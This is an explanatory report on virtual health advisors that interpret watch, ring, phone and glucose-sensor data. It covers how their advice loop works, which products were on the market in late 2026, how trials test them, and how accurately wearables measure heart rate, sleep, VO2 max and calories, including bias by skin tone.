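# Virtual health advisors that use wearable and phone data: how they work, what trials show and where they fail

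## What virtual health advisors are and how they work in outline

A virtual health advisor is software that interprets data from a person's own devices and recommends actions to improve their health. The devices are mostly watches, rings and phones, and sometimes scales and glucose sensors. The recommendations concern sleep, exercise and diet and, in some clinical programmes, the treatment of conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. An app that only displays a step count is not an advisor, and neither is a chatbot that answers health questions without access to the person's measurements. The distinction has become hard to draw because companies have been adding advice to tracking apps and tracking data to chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people bring health questions to the company's chatbot every week, and since July 2026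 adults in the United States can let it use data from their watches when it answers.

### The loop

Virtual health advisors repeat five steps: sense, infer, decide, advise, and observe the response. Ruth, an invented example of a user, is 46, wears a watch day and night, and is training for a 10-kilometre race. She plans to do an interval session (short hard runs with rests between them) on Wednesday, but she sleeps badly on Tuesday night.

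Sensing happens while Ruth is in bed. Her watch shines light into the skin of her wrist and measures how much comes back, which changes with each pulse of blood. A motion sensor records how she moves. By morning the sensors have produced a very long series of numbers that would mean nothing to her.

Algorithms on the watch and phone then turn the series into derived metrics, which are numbers estimated from raw signals. Here they are 5 hours 20 minutes of sleep and a resting heart rate of 63 beats per minute. Some derived metrics are much less accurate than others. The software next compares them with Ruth's personal baseline, her own usual range, which is about 7 hours and 56 beats. This comparison matters more than the reading itself, because a resting heart rate of 63 is unremarkable in an adult but seven beats above normal for her. Short sleep could have raised it, but so could wine,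 a hot bedroom, Monday's training or the start of an infection, and the watch data alone may not be enough to tell which.

In the decision step, a fixed rule, a learning algorithm or a language model selects an action, depending on the product. The options include leaving Ruth's plan alone, lightening it, asking her a question, advising her to see a doctor, and staying silent, which is the best choice on many mornings. The system must also choose when to act, since a suggestion about training is useless once the training is over. For Ruth, it decides to suggest an easy 30-minute run instead of the intervals and to notify her at seven in the morning.

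Another component puts the advice into words, either by filling in a template or by generating text. Ruth reads that she slept less than usual, that her resting heart rate is up, and that she might run gently today and move the intervals to Friday. If she replies that she has a sore throat, a conversational system can revise the suggestion, whereas a template cannot.

That evening Ruth's watch records whether she ran and how hard, and the next morning it measures her resting heart rate again. This observation step uses the same sensors as the first step. A simple product only adds the new data to Ruth's history, while a system that learns also uses them to adjust what it suggests the next time she has a similar night.

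An error at one step of the loop carries into every later step. If the sleep estimate is an hour too low, the advice will be based on the wrong figure but will read just as smoothly as if the figure were right.

Commercial products carry out these steps differently. According to *I tried the new Apple Health app* (Snyder, 2026), Apple's new Readiness feature gives a score from zero to ten and one of four recommendations: "Recover," "Pace Yourself," "Ready," or "Go For It." ChatGPT can give advice that no one listed in advance. In an example from OpenAI's launch announcement, it recommends a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout.

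### From step goals to language models

The early consumer products also had a loop, but their decisions took almost nothing about the person into account. The best-known goal, 10,000 steps a day, goes back to a pedometer that a Japanese company sold in the 1960s under a name meaning "10,000-step meter". Fitness trackers later made the number familiar around the world. Everyone got the same goal, though a postal worker would pass it before lunch and a retired person with a bad hip might never reach it. Other rules were just as crude, such as a buzz on the wrist after an hour without movement.

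Later programmes gradually tailored their advice more closely to the individual. An early step was to set the goal from the person's own record, so that someone who averages 4,000 steps gets a target of 4,500. Researchers then began to tailor the timing as well. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a programme that uses current data to decide whether, when and how to prompt a person. It might suggest a walk to someone who has been sitting for a long time on a dry afternoon, but hold the suggestion back while that person is driving. The messages usually came from a library that people had written in advance.

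Large language models (LLMs) removed that restriction. They are trained on text, answer in ordinary language, and can write and run code. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, released a coach built on an OpenAI model in September 2023, and other companies followed. The main gain was that users could ask questions the app had no screen for. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025), which describes a Google research prototype, contrasts asking for one's average hours of sleep over the last month with asking how to sleep better. An ordinary chart can answer the first question, but the second takes a calculation, some knowledge of sleep and some skill at coaching.

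Many such questions also need more than one step, so developers build agents, which are LLMs that work in several steps and use tools such as code, search or a health database. Suppose Ruth asks whether she is getting fitter. Her watch has no single number for that, so an agent has to choose which data to use and over what period, write and run code to make the comparison, and explain the result. It might use her resting heart rate, her pace on a familiar route, or the watch's estimate of her VO2 max, the highest rate at which her body can use oxygen during exercise. Google's prototype divides this work among three LLM agents (a data analyst, a health expert and a coach) and has another component to coordinate them.

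A clinician can read every message in a library of 200 before any user does, but nobody can read everything a language model might generate. Developers therefore have to test a sample of answers and hope that the rest are similar. This may be partly why the older methods are still in use. Apps now often combine fixed rules, adaptive goals and language models, and the user may not be able to tell which of them produced a given suggestion.

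### Products on the market in late 2026

Google has gone furthest in making an LLM coach the centre of its app. It replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health in the first half of 2026, and Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, describes the Health Coach as one of the main additions. The coach runs on Google's Gemini models. It summarises the user's data through the day, answers questions and draws up training plans. Google also sells new hardware to use with the coach. The most recent device is the $179.99 Fitbit Edge, which has been in shops since 27 October, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google's Fitbit Edge tracker arrives with Gemini coaching software*.

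OpenAI, which had no device of its own, announced a separate health area for ChatGPT in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and opened it to a limited group. More than 70% of those users' health conversations took place outside that area, for instance while they were planning meals. The version launched in July therefore lets ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. Android support followed in November. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same update brought health data to Dots, an OpenAI assistant that offers reminders and suggestions unprompted. The service is still limited to the United States. OpenAI states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment, which is relevant to which regulations apply.

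Apple showed its redesigned Health app in September and included it in test versions of iOS 27.2, the iPhone's operating system, but removed it in October (Hall, *iOS 27.2 beta 4 no longer includes Apple's overhauled Health app*, 2026). The app returned on 3 November in a test version of iOS 27.3, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App* (2026). The public still did not have it in early December, when *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here* (Blake, 2026) described a final test build for developers and a possible public release the following week.

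It is not entirely clear how much advice Apple's app will give. *Apple's new Health app returns in the first iOS 27.3 beta* (Cipriani, 2026) quotes Apple's promise of practical guidance, for example on changing a bedtime routine after several nights of interrupted sleep. Snyder used the September test version and found short summaries backed by charts, with little advice in them. But Snyder could not try Readiness, because it needs the sensors in Apple's newest watches, which measure heart rate every five seconds.

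Samsung is also still testing its chatbot, Health Assistant, which by July 2026 was open as a beta to eligible users in the United States (Holt, 2026, *Samsung aims to help you make more sense of health data*). Oura, which makes a smart ring, released Oura Advisor to its members in 2025.

| Product | Status in early December 2026 | Data it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Google Health Coach | Released | Sleep, workouts and activity from Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watches; Bhatia notes Google's promise of syncing with other platforms, including Apple Health |
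| ChatGPT Health | Released, US only | Apple Health, US medical records, and accounts with One Medical (a clinic chain) and Function Health (a blood-testing service); Faisal adds Health Connect, Google's store of health data on Android phones |
| Samsung Health Assistant | Beta for eligible US users, opened in July | Health data that Samsung users collect |
| Apple's redesigned Health app | Final test build | Sleep, activity, resting heart rate, heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats) and VO2 max from Apple Watch; laboratory results if the user adds them |
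| Oura Advisor | Released | Sleep, heart rate, heart rate variability, skin temperature and activity from the Oura ring |
| WHOOP's coach | Released | Sleep, heart rate, heart rate variability and exercise strain from the WHOOP band |

A device maker's own advisor works with all the data the device produces. ChatGPT gets only the data other apps share, and OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a help page, says that some companies' own scores may not transfer. If Ruth wore an Oura ring, ChatGPT might have her hours of sleep but not her readiness score, so it could assess the same night differently from Oura's advisor.

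Medical records can help an advisor interpret wearable data. Beta-blockers, a common type of heart medicine, slow the pulse, so an advisor with access to Ruth's prescriptions could interpret her resting heart rate better than one with only data from her ring, provided the records are correct. OpenAI cautions that a medicine may stay on the list after a person has stopped taking it, and asks users to correct such entries.

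### How to tell whether the advice works

Suppose Ruth takes the easy run, and on Thursday morning her resting heart rate is back to 57. She may well credit the advice, but the drop could have happened without it. If her morning readings vary by chance around 56 with a standard deviation of 3 beats, about one in a hundred will be 63 or higher, and the best guess for the morning after is 56 whatever she does. Because advisors step in when a reading is unusual, and unusual readings tend to be followed by ordinary ones, nearly any advice will look good if it is judged by the observation step alone.

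A randomised trial deals with this. Researchers assign people by chance to either the advisor or a comparison group, then compare the groups' averages. Lucky recoveries affect both averages equally, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. If the comparison group gets no watch, the trial measures the combined effect of the watch and the advice. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers need to give both groups the same watch but only one group the recommendations.

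Sometimes a new treatment is compared with one that already works, such as a human coach, and only has to be about as good because it is cheaper or easier to get. A noninferiority trial tests whether the new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin set in advance. In an invented trial with a margin of 1 kg, people with a human coach lose 4.0 kg on average and people with the software lose 3.7 kg, which is 0.3 kg less. If the 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.2 kg in the software's favour to 0.8 kg against it, the software is noninferior, because even the unfavourable end is within the margin. A smaller trial with the same averages might give an interval reaching 1.4 kg against the software, which would not show noninferiority. The margin is a judgement, and a wide one makes the test easy to pass. The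 result is also of little use if the human coaching did not work.

Much of the published evidence on LLM advisors consists of ratings of their answers. Health experts and users spent more than 1,100 hours evaluating Google's prototype and preferred its answers to those of simpler systems. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios developed with hundreds of physicians, who also helped define what a good response should contain. Such ratings can identify advice that is wrong, unclear or unsafe, but they do not show whether people who received the advice slept longer or walked further.

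Changes in behaviour, such as steps per day or hours of sleep, are closer to what users want but can be hard to measure accurately. The watch that delivers the advice often also counts the steps, so a person who enjoys the advice may wear the watch for more of the day and record more steps without walking more. Changes in health are even harder to show. Blood pressure, weight and HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over about three months) change slowly and for many reasons, so trials that measure them need more people and more time.

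Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the next. Ruth could ignore a suggestion that every sports physician would approve. She could also follow it for a year and be no healthier, because she was already fit.

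## What wearables and phones measure, and how accurately

A watch or ring has only a few sensors, and most of the numbers in its app come from an optical sensor that follows the pulse and a motion sensor. Some devices add a thermometer or a GPS receiver. Much of the error arises when software uses these signals to estimate something the sensors cannot measure, so the same watch can be very accurate for heart rate but poor for calories.

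### Heart rate and its variability

Photoplethysmography (PPG) reads the pulse from reflected light. The light is usually green, which blood absorbs, so when a heartbeat pushes more blood into the small vessels of the skin, a little less light returns. This produces a small pulsing signal on top of a much larger steady one. Software removes the steady part, finds the peaks in what is left and measures the time between them. Peaks 0.8 seconds apart mean a heart rate of 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75 beats per minute. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, suggest that heart rate can still be measured from a dimmer signal because the software has to find the peaks, but their absolute height matters little.

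Heart rate variability (HRV) needs more exact timing than heart rate. A common version subtracts each interval between beats from the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Intervals of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds give an HRV of 37 milliseconds. If the software places the middle peak 20 milliseconds late, the intervals become 800, 860, 790 and 850, and HRV rises to 64 milliseconds, while the heart rate stays at 73 beats per minute. Real devices use many more beats, so a single error has less effect, but many small errors still inflate HRV.

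In *Biostrap Kairos Wristband Versus Electrocardiography for Resting Heart Rate Variability Assessment*, Flatt, Blalock and colleagues (2025) tested the wristband on young adults at rest. Its heart rate readings agreed very well with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, but several of its HRV measures agreed poorly. Readings can be better during sleep, when the arm is mostly still. In *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025) compared five devices with an ECG over 536 nights in 13 healthy adults. The third-generation Oura ring's resting heart rate was off by 1.7% on average, which would be about one beat per minute for Ruth. *The Influence of Sleep and Autonomic Recovery on Performance in World-Class Swimmers*, which used the same ring, reports that its HRV was off by 7.2%.

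WHOOP's band did less well than the Oura rings. Two WHOOP employees, Grosicki and Presby (2025), replied in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence* that a fair comparison needs the same measuring window. They have an obvious conflict of interest, but HRV does change through the night, so Ruth should not compare her HRV with that of a friend who wears another brand.

Heart rate is harder to measure during exercise. In *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements*, Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026) had healthy adults in Dublin wear a Google Pixel Watch 3 and a chest strap while running on a treadmill until they could not continue. The watch read 2.4 beats per minute too low on average. Its limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences from the chest strap, ran from 24 beats too low to 20 too high. Two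 of the 33 runners caused much of the spread, with errors of up to 61 beats. Without them, the limits were 12 too low and 8 too high.

On a stationary bike, by contrast, Mulholland and colleagues found limits of only about 2 beats either way for an Apple Watch Series 8. Movement explains a large part of the difference, but not all of it, because the devices and the averaging of the readings differed too. A swinging arm shifts the sensor against the skin, especially under a loose strap, and the rhythm of the swing can be close to that of a fast pulse. Optical readings also tend to lag when effort changes, as *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* notes. In weight training, *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* found the largest errors immediately after a set.

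### Steps and sleep

The motion sensor, an accelerometer, measures acceleration in three directions many times a second. Walking makes the acceleration rise and fall regularly, and software counts a step for each peak that is large enough and follows the last one at a plausible interval. This works well on the wrist as long as the arm moves with the legs. *Step Count Accuracy of the Life Plus Connected Watch* reports that in treadmill tests at set speeds, wrist counts were close to a count from video in both healthy adults and heart patients. The peaks shrink if the hand is holding something steady. *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor* reports that the Apple Watch Series 8 undercounted steps in people walking with aids, most of all with a walker.

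Wearables count steps less accurately in daily life than on treadmills. In *Monitoring Steps and Heart Rate Using a Withings Smartwatch*, 14 children and adolescents with cancer had a median of 2,213 steps a day on the watch and 5,697 on a research accelerometer. In *Comparison of Students' Physical Activity at Different Times*, healthy adults averaged 5,929 steps a day on a fitness band and 7,276 on an accelerometer, a gap of 19%. The average error for an individual reading was much larger, 56%, because overcounts and undercounts partly cancel in the group average. The accelerometers in both comparisons also estimate steps, so some of the disagreement may come from their errors.

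Sleep tracking combines movement and pulse data. People move less when they fall asleep, less again in deep sleep, and hardly at all in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Heart rate falls at sleep onset, and HRV changes from stage to stage. An algorithm learns which combinations of movement and pulse usually go with which stage, then labels each short stretch of the night as awake, light, deep or REM. The reference method is polysomnography, a night in a laboratory with sensors for brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. A trained person then assigns a stage to each 30 seconds of the recording. A watch can't measure brain activity, which largely defines the stages, so it infers them from movement and pulse.

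In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (2025), Schyvens, Peters and colleagues tested six devices on 62 adults, 52 of them men. Some participants had suspected sleep apnoea. Each participant spent one night in the laboratory wearing two to four of the devices.

| Device | Average error in total sleep | Average error in deep sleep | Waking time correctly detected | Recordings wholly or partly lost |
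|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | +20 min | −25 min | 52% | 15 of 35 |
| Fitbit Sense | +6 min | −4 min | 49% | 8 of 45 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | +11 min | −2 min | 48% | 4 of 43 |
| WHOOP 4.0 | +24 min | +31 min | 40% | 5 of 45 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | +38 min | +44 min | 29% | 18 of 43 |
| Withings Scanwatch | +40 min | Combines deep and REM sleep | 31% | 0 of 41 |

All six devices detected more than 90% of sleep but missed about half of waking time or more, because someone lying awake and still moves about as little as someone asleep. The more time a person spends awake in bed, the more a device with these error rates overestimates their sleep. For example, a watch might correctly label 95% of sleeping minutes and 50% of waking minutes. If Ruth sleeps for seven hours and lies awake for one, it reports 429 minutes of sleep, which is nine too many. If she sleeps for five hours and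 lies awake for three, it reports 375 minutes, which is 75 too many. An advisor using this data would then be least accurate after bad nights, when its advice matters most. Schyvens and colleagues did not find that errors varied systematically with sleep length, but few of their participants slept as little as five hours.

Rings may detect waking better. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 review, gives the third-generation Oura ring 73 to 75% for detecting waking, but only 53% accuracy for sleep stages. Studies can also rank the same model differently. The Apple Watch Series 8 had the best stage agreement in Schyvens and colleagues' test, with a kappa of 0.53 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). In a 2023 comparison summarised in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, its kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4,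 behind watches from Google, Samsung and Fitbit. Even trained scorers do not fully agree, so no device can be expected to get close to 1. *Evaluation of a Contactless Sleep Monitoring Device for Sleep Stage Detection* reports a kappa of 0.71 between two people who scored the same recordings.

### VO2 max, calories and readiness

A laboratory measures VO2 max by analysing a person's breath during exercise to exhaustion. A watch can't analyse breath, so it estimates VO2 max from easier exercise. Companies keep their algorithms private, but a textbook version of the calculation uses heart rate and running speed. Running on the flat at 9 km/h takes about 30 ml of oxygen per kilogram per minute (ml/kg/min) on top of the 3.5 a person uses at rest. Suppose Ruth's heart rate at that speed is 150. Her resting rate is 56, and the usual formula, 220 minus age, gives her a maximum of 174. She is therefore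 using 94 of the 118 beats between her resting and maximum rates, or 80%. If 80% of her capacity supplies 30 ml, all of it would supply about 38, and adding the resting 3.5 gives a VO2 max of about 41.

Each input can be wrong. On a hot day, Ruth's heart rate at the same speed might be 156, which would lower the estimate to 39 even though her fitness had not changed. If her true maximum heart rate is 184, which would not be unusual, the same calculation should give 44.

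Lambe and colleagues compared the Pixel Watch 3's VO2 max estimates with laboratory values in 26 of their participants. The average error was −0.5 ml/kg/min, but the limits of agreement ran from −12.6 to +11.5. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) found an average error of −6.3 and limits from −18.2 to +5.7 in 35 healthy young adults. The Apple Watch put five of them in the correct fitness band for their age and sex, and 18 at least two bands out. These errors are large enough to matter for health advice, since the same paper cites an 11% lower risk of death for each additional 3.5 ml/kg/min.

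*Accuracy of wearables for determining the maximal oxygen uptake and lactate threshold*, a review from December 2025, is more favourable and concludes that a Garmin watch and an outdoor run of 10 to 15 minutes are a good option for athletes. The disagreement is partly about what counts as accurate. Lambe and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of Garmin, Polar and Fitbit devices in which the average error was small but the limits were still about 10 ml/kg/min either way. Such errors may be tolerable in a study of thousands of people, where they average out, but Ruth has only her own reading, which could be off by that much.

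Calorie estimates combine heart rate and motion with age, sex, height and weight. They can be wrong because heart rate also rises with heat, caffeine and stress, and because two people can use different amounts of energy for the same movement. In the Pixel Watch test, where the average session used 173 kcal, the average error was 15%, but it ranged from 2% to 49% between participants. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a 2026 review of reviews, cites average errors for the Apple Watch from 14% to 211% across studies. If Ruth's watch shows 400 kcal for a run and she eats 400 kcal more to compensate, she could easily be off by 60 kcal, and perhaps by much more.

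Readiness scores are calculated from other estimates, such as sleep, resting heart rate and HRV. The software compares each input with the wearer's personal baseline, converts it into points and adds up the points using weights the company has chosen. Oura's sleep score comes with separate scores from 0 to 100 for efficiency, restfulness, latency (the time taken to fall asleep) and timing, according to *Comparing self-reported sleep quality and wearable-derived sleep metrics*. Errors in the inputs carry over into the score. If a score gave 50 of its 100 points for eight hours of sleep, an hour awake that the watch mistook for sleep would add about six points. Heart rate, HRV and sleep stages all use the same optical signal, so one loose ring can distort all three.

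Readiness has no reference method, unlike oxygen uptake, which a laboratory can measure. Researchers can therefore only check whether a readiness score predicts something else, such as performance or illness.

### Glucose sensors and phones

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) measures glucose in the fluid between cells, using a thin filament just under the skin. In most models, an enzyme on the filament reacts with glucose to produce a small electric current, which software converts into a glucose value. Glucose takes some minutes to pass from the blood into this fluid, so the reading lags behind blood glucose when levels change quickly, as they do after a meal.

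The usual measure of a glucose sensor's accuracy is the average gap between its readings and reference readings, as a percentage of the reference. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* (2025) gives an expected range of 10 to 12%. Results vary by device and population. *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety* found a gap of 9.1% for the Yuwell CT3 in Chinese adults with diabetes, and cites other studies that found 13.6% for the Dexcom G7 and 14.8% for the FreeStyle Libre Pro. A 2026 review, *Advantages of Continuous and Non-Invasive Glucose Monitoring in the Geriatric Population*, reports 13.7% after meals in older adults without diabetes, compared with 8.0% for a fingerstick test.

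Errors of this size matter most for people whose glucose does not vary much. If a healthy person's sensor readings peak at 150 mg/dL after porridge and 140 after toast, the difference is about 7%, less than the typical error of one reading. Part of the sensor's error may be the same on both mornings and cancel out, but a single comparison is still weak grounds for recommending toast over porridge.

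A phone mainly adds context. Its location data can show that Ruth is travelling, and screen use at two in the morning is fairly good evidence that she was awake, even if her watch recorded sleep. It can also count steps, but only while she carries it. Some of the most useful information is what she types, since a wrist sensor can't detect a sore throat, a missed tablet or what she ate. Typed reports also contain errors, because people forget, round off and leave things out.

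Phones can also use the camera to estimate heart rate from tiny colour changes in the face. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (2025) describes a system that does this during normal phone use and discards low-confidence readings. The system obtained fewer successful readings from people with the darkest skin.

### Missing data and changes of device

Recordings were lost in the sleep study even though staff had charged and synchronised every device. At home there are more ways to lose data. Eight of the 34 people in the Pixel Watch study got no VO2 max estimate within a week of the laboratory test because they wore the watch too little or recorded too few runs. Missing step data is harder to notice because the app still displays a total. If Ruth leaves her watch on the charger until noon, the day may look inactive, and an advisor that does not check wear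 time might tell her to move more.

Gaps in the data are not random, either. People take watches off when they are ill, busy or tired of them, so the remaining data may come mostly from their better days. Devices also drop readings automatically when the signal is poor, so the remaining readings make the signal look cleaner than it was.

A change of device can look like a change in health. Going by the average errors in the table, someone who switched from the Apple Watch Series 8 to the WHOOP 4.0 would record nearly an hour more deep sleep a night, even if their sleep stayed the same. *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring* (2026) compared a wrist device with a bedside radar sensor on the same nights. Their estimates of total sleep differed by 4 minutes on average, but their estimates of time awake differed by 16 minutes.

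Software updates can have a similar effect without the user buying anything. Garmin updated its watch's software three times during Mulholland and colleagues' study, and the researchers could not opt out. They did not expect the updates to affect their results, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

### Skin tone and body type

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs green light, so in darker skin less light reaches the blood vessels and returns to the sensor. Researchers disagree about whether this makes heart rate readings less accurate, and two small cycling studies from 2025 had nearly opposite results. Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, tested the Fitbit Charge 5 on 25 young adults. At rest, the average error was 2 to 3 beats per minute in every skin-tone group. During hard exercise, it was 3.5 beats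 per minute for people with light skin and 16.5 for people with dark skin.

Mulholland and colleagues measured the skin colour of 28 adults with an instrument, which is more reliable than judging it by eye. Skin colour had no detectable effect on the heart-rate error of the Apple or Garmin watch, and changed the error of a workplace-monitoring armband by about one beat. However, the researchers removed extreme readings before this analysis. People with dark skin were 36% of the participants but produced 56 to 62% of those extreme readings, depending on the device, and half of the Apple Watch's unexplained missing data.

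The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In Hung and colleagues' dark-skinned group, the error during hard exercise had a standard deviation of 26.5 beats, well above the average error of 16.5, which suggests that a few readings were very wrong and many were reasonable. Darker skin might have little effect on an ordinary reading but make the software more likely to lose the pulse altogether. This is a guess, because the hard-exercise figure comes from 26 readings of at most nine people, and the studies used different watches.

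Other evidence is inconclusive. Of the ten studies in a review that both papers cite, four found lower accuracy in darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four watches on 58 people. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest skin) to VI (darkest), the average error was about 4.5% for type V and under 3% for types III and IV, but only four participants had type V skin.

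Body fat may weaken the optical signal more than pigment does. Kostrna and colleagues cite simulations in which the darkest skin reduced signal quality by up to 15% and severe obesity by more than 60%. In their own measurements, people with a high body mass index had more systematic error in one direction, but the average size of the error was not significantly larger. The risk of bias could be greater for metrics that depend on the shape of the pulse as well as its timing. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) makes this point about blood pressure estimates, but describes the bias as plausible, not demonstrated.

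The uncertainty is partly due to who takes part in the tests. In *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 validation studies of optical measurements. The median share of participants was zero for people over 65, people with obesity and people with the two darkest skin types. Lambe and colleagues' two VO2 max studies included nobody with those skin types, and most participants were young and very fit. Published accuracy figures, such as a heart rate error of a few beats per minute, therefore come mostly from people quite different from a 70-year-old with obesity.

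### Telling a real change from noise

An advisor often needs to know whether a number has changed more than whether it is exactly right. A constant error does no harm here. If Ruth's watch always reads her VO2 max 6 ml/kg/min too low, a rise of 3 is still a rise of 3. What matters is the standard error of measurement, the typical random error of a single reading. A difference between two readings contains the random errors of both, which makes its typical error √2 times as large, and 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 times that:

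smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

If a watch's VO2 max estimates have a standard error of 2 ml/kg/min, two readings must differ by about 5.5 ml/kg/min to show a real change with 95% confidence. If the watch gives Ruth 41 in March and 44 in June, she may well be fitter, but the difference is small enough to be measurement error.

The figure of 2 is an assumption. Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent study of how closely repeated Apple Watch estimates agree. The figure can't be derived from their own limits of agreement, which combine random error with errors that stay constant for each person. Laboratory tests also have a standard error of about 2.6, according to the same paper, so even two laboratory results would have to differ by about 7 to indicate a real change.

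Comparing one reading with a long-run average can detect a smaller change than comparing two single readings, because the average has very little random error and the threshold no longer includes the factor of √2. If Ruth's resting heart rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, two single mornings must differ by 8.3 beats before the difference is unlikely to be chance, but one morning must differ from her baseline by only 5.9. Her increase of seven beats after the bad night is large enough when compared with her baseline, but would not be if compared with another single morning.

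Averaging several readings at the start and end of the period also helps. With four independent VO2 max estimates in March and four in June, the smallest detectable change falls from 5.5 to about 2.8. The estimates are not independent if all the June runs took place in a heatwave. If Ruth bought a new watch in May, the constant errors no longer cancel, however many readings she averages.

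## How readings become a judgement about one person's health

Software needs something to compare readings with, because a reading can change without any effect on health and a dangerous reading can stay the same every day. The simplest comparisons are with the range in the population and the person's own baseline. A more complex method is to use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort people into groups, such as those with and without high blood pressure. Many newer classifiers build on a large model that developers first trained on unlabelled wearable data.

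### Population ranges and personal baselines

Population ranges come from measurements of many people, often combined with studies of who later became ill. Doctors define high blood pressure this way. Under American guidelines, a person has hypertension if their average home reading is at least 130 mm Hg systolic or 80 mm Hg diastolic, whatever their readings were a year ago. Apple (2025) used these guidelines to validate its watch's hypertension notification.

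Resting heart rate suits this method less well, because healthy people differ so much. Software that uses a personal baseline instead can express each reading as a z-score:

z = (today's value − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

Ruth's resting heart rate has a mean of 56 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 3, so a reading of 63 has a z-score of 7 ÷ 3, or 2.3. If her sleep averages seven hours with a standard deviation of 50 minutes, a night of 5 hours 20 minutes has a z-score of −2. The z-score puts heart rate and sleep on the same scale, so software can compare or combine them.

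The judgement depends heavily on which days the software counts as usual. With only 14 days of data, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 20%. If the software estimates Ruth's at 2.4 beats when it is really 3, a rise of only 4.8 beats gives a z of 2, and she will get more than twice as many chance alerts as the threshold should allow. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to catch up when she gets fitter.

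A moving baseline also hides slow changes. If Ruth's resting heart rate rose by one beat per minute each month, her 30-day average would rise too, and today's value would stay only about half a beat per minute above it. Someone who has had high blood pressure for ten years has a high baseline, so a personal comparison would show nothing wrong. Personal baselines are therefore better for detecting sudden changes, such as those caused by an infection, and population thresholds are better for detecting long-standing conditions.

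### Why ordinary days set off alerts

If a metric is normally distributed around its mean, z is above 2 on about 2.3% of ordinary days. But an advisor checks several metrics every day. With five independent metrics, the chance that none exceeds the threshold is 0.977⁵, or 0.89, so at least one does on about 11% of ordinary days. Ruth would get about 40 false alarms a year. If the software also flagged unusually low values, as it would have to for short sleep, she would get false alarms on 21% of ordinary days.

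A threshold of 3 would cut the 11% to less than 1%, but it would miss more real problems. Suppose an infection raises Ruth's resting heart rate by seven beats on average. On any one morning, a threshold of 2 would detect it 63% of the time and a threshold of 3 only 25% of the time.

Another option is to wait until two metrics are unusual on the same day. If five metrics were independent, that would happen by chance on only about 0.5% of days, but wearable metrics are not independent. If a loose strap has distorted several of them at once, the second unusual reading adds little evidence. Waiting for a second unusual morning has a similar weakness, because a hot or stressful week affects several nights in a row.

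### Classifiers and pretrained models

High blood pressure changes how blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, which slightly alters the pulse wave that a watch records. Nobody has a simple rule for detecting hypertension from that wave, so developers train a classifier on data from people whose blood pressure they know. Each labelled example may take weeks of cuff readings to collect, while millions of watches already collect pulse data without labels.

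Pretraining makes use of pulse recordings without blood pressure readings, which are easier to collect than recordings with them. Apple first used a large collection of these recordings to train a feature extractor, a neural network that turns raw pulse signals into a set of numbers describing them. It then used readings from home cuffs to train much simpler linear models on those numbers. The training set with cuff readings had 3,216 people, whereas the whole development effort drew on more than 100,000.

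Training on unlabelled data still requires a task. In Google's hypertension research, the model was trained to identify which recordings came from the same person, according to *加个AI功能，旧款智能手表就能测血压？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. A model can succeed at this only by picking up features that stay stable in one person and differ between people. Some of these features probably reflect the state of the blood vessels, but others could reflect how tightly someone wears the strap, so labelled data is then needed to determine which ones matter.

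Both companies average many readings before reaching a judgement. Apple's software scores a 60-second stretch of pulse data about every two hours while the wearer sits still, discards scores from sleep, and averages the rest over 30 days. It notifies the wearer if the average is above a threshold, but never gives a blood pressure value.

### What an alert means

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't get one. In Apple's validation study, 585 of the 1,863 people in the main analysis had hypertension according to 30 days of home cuff readings. The sensitivity was 41.2% and the specificity was 92.3%.

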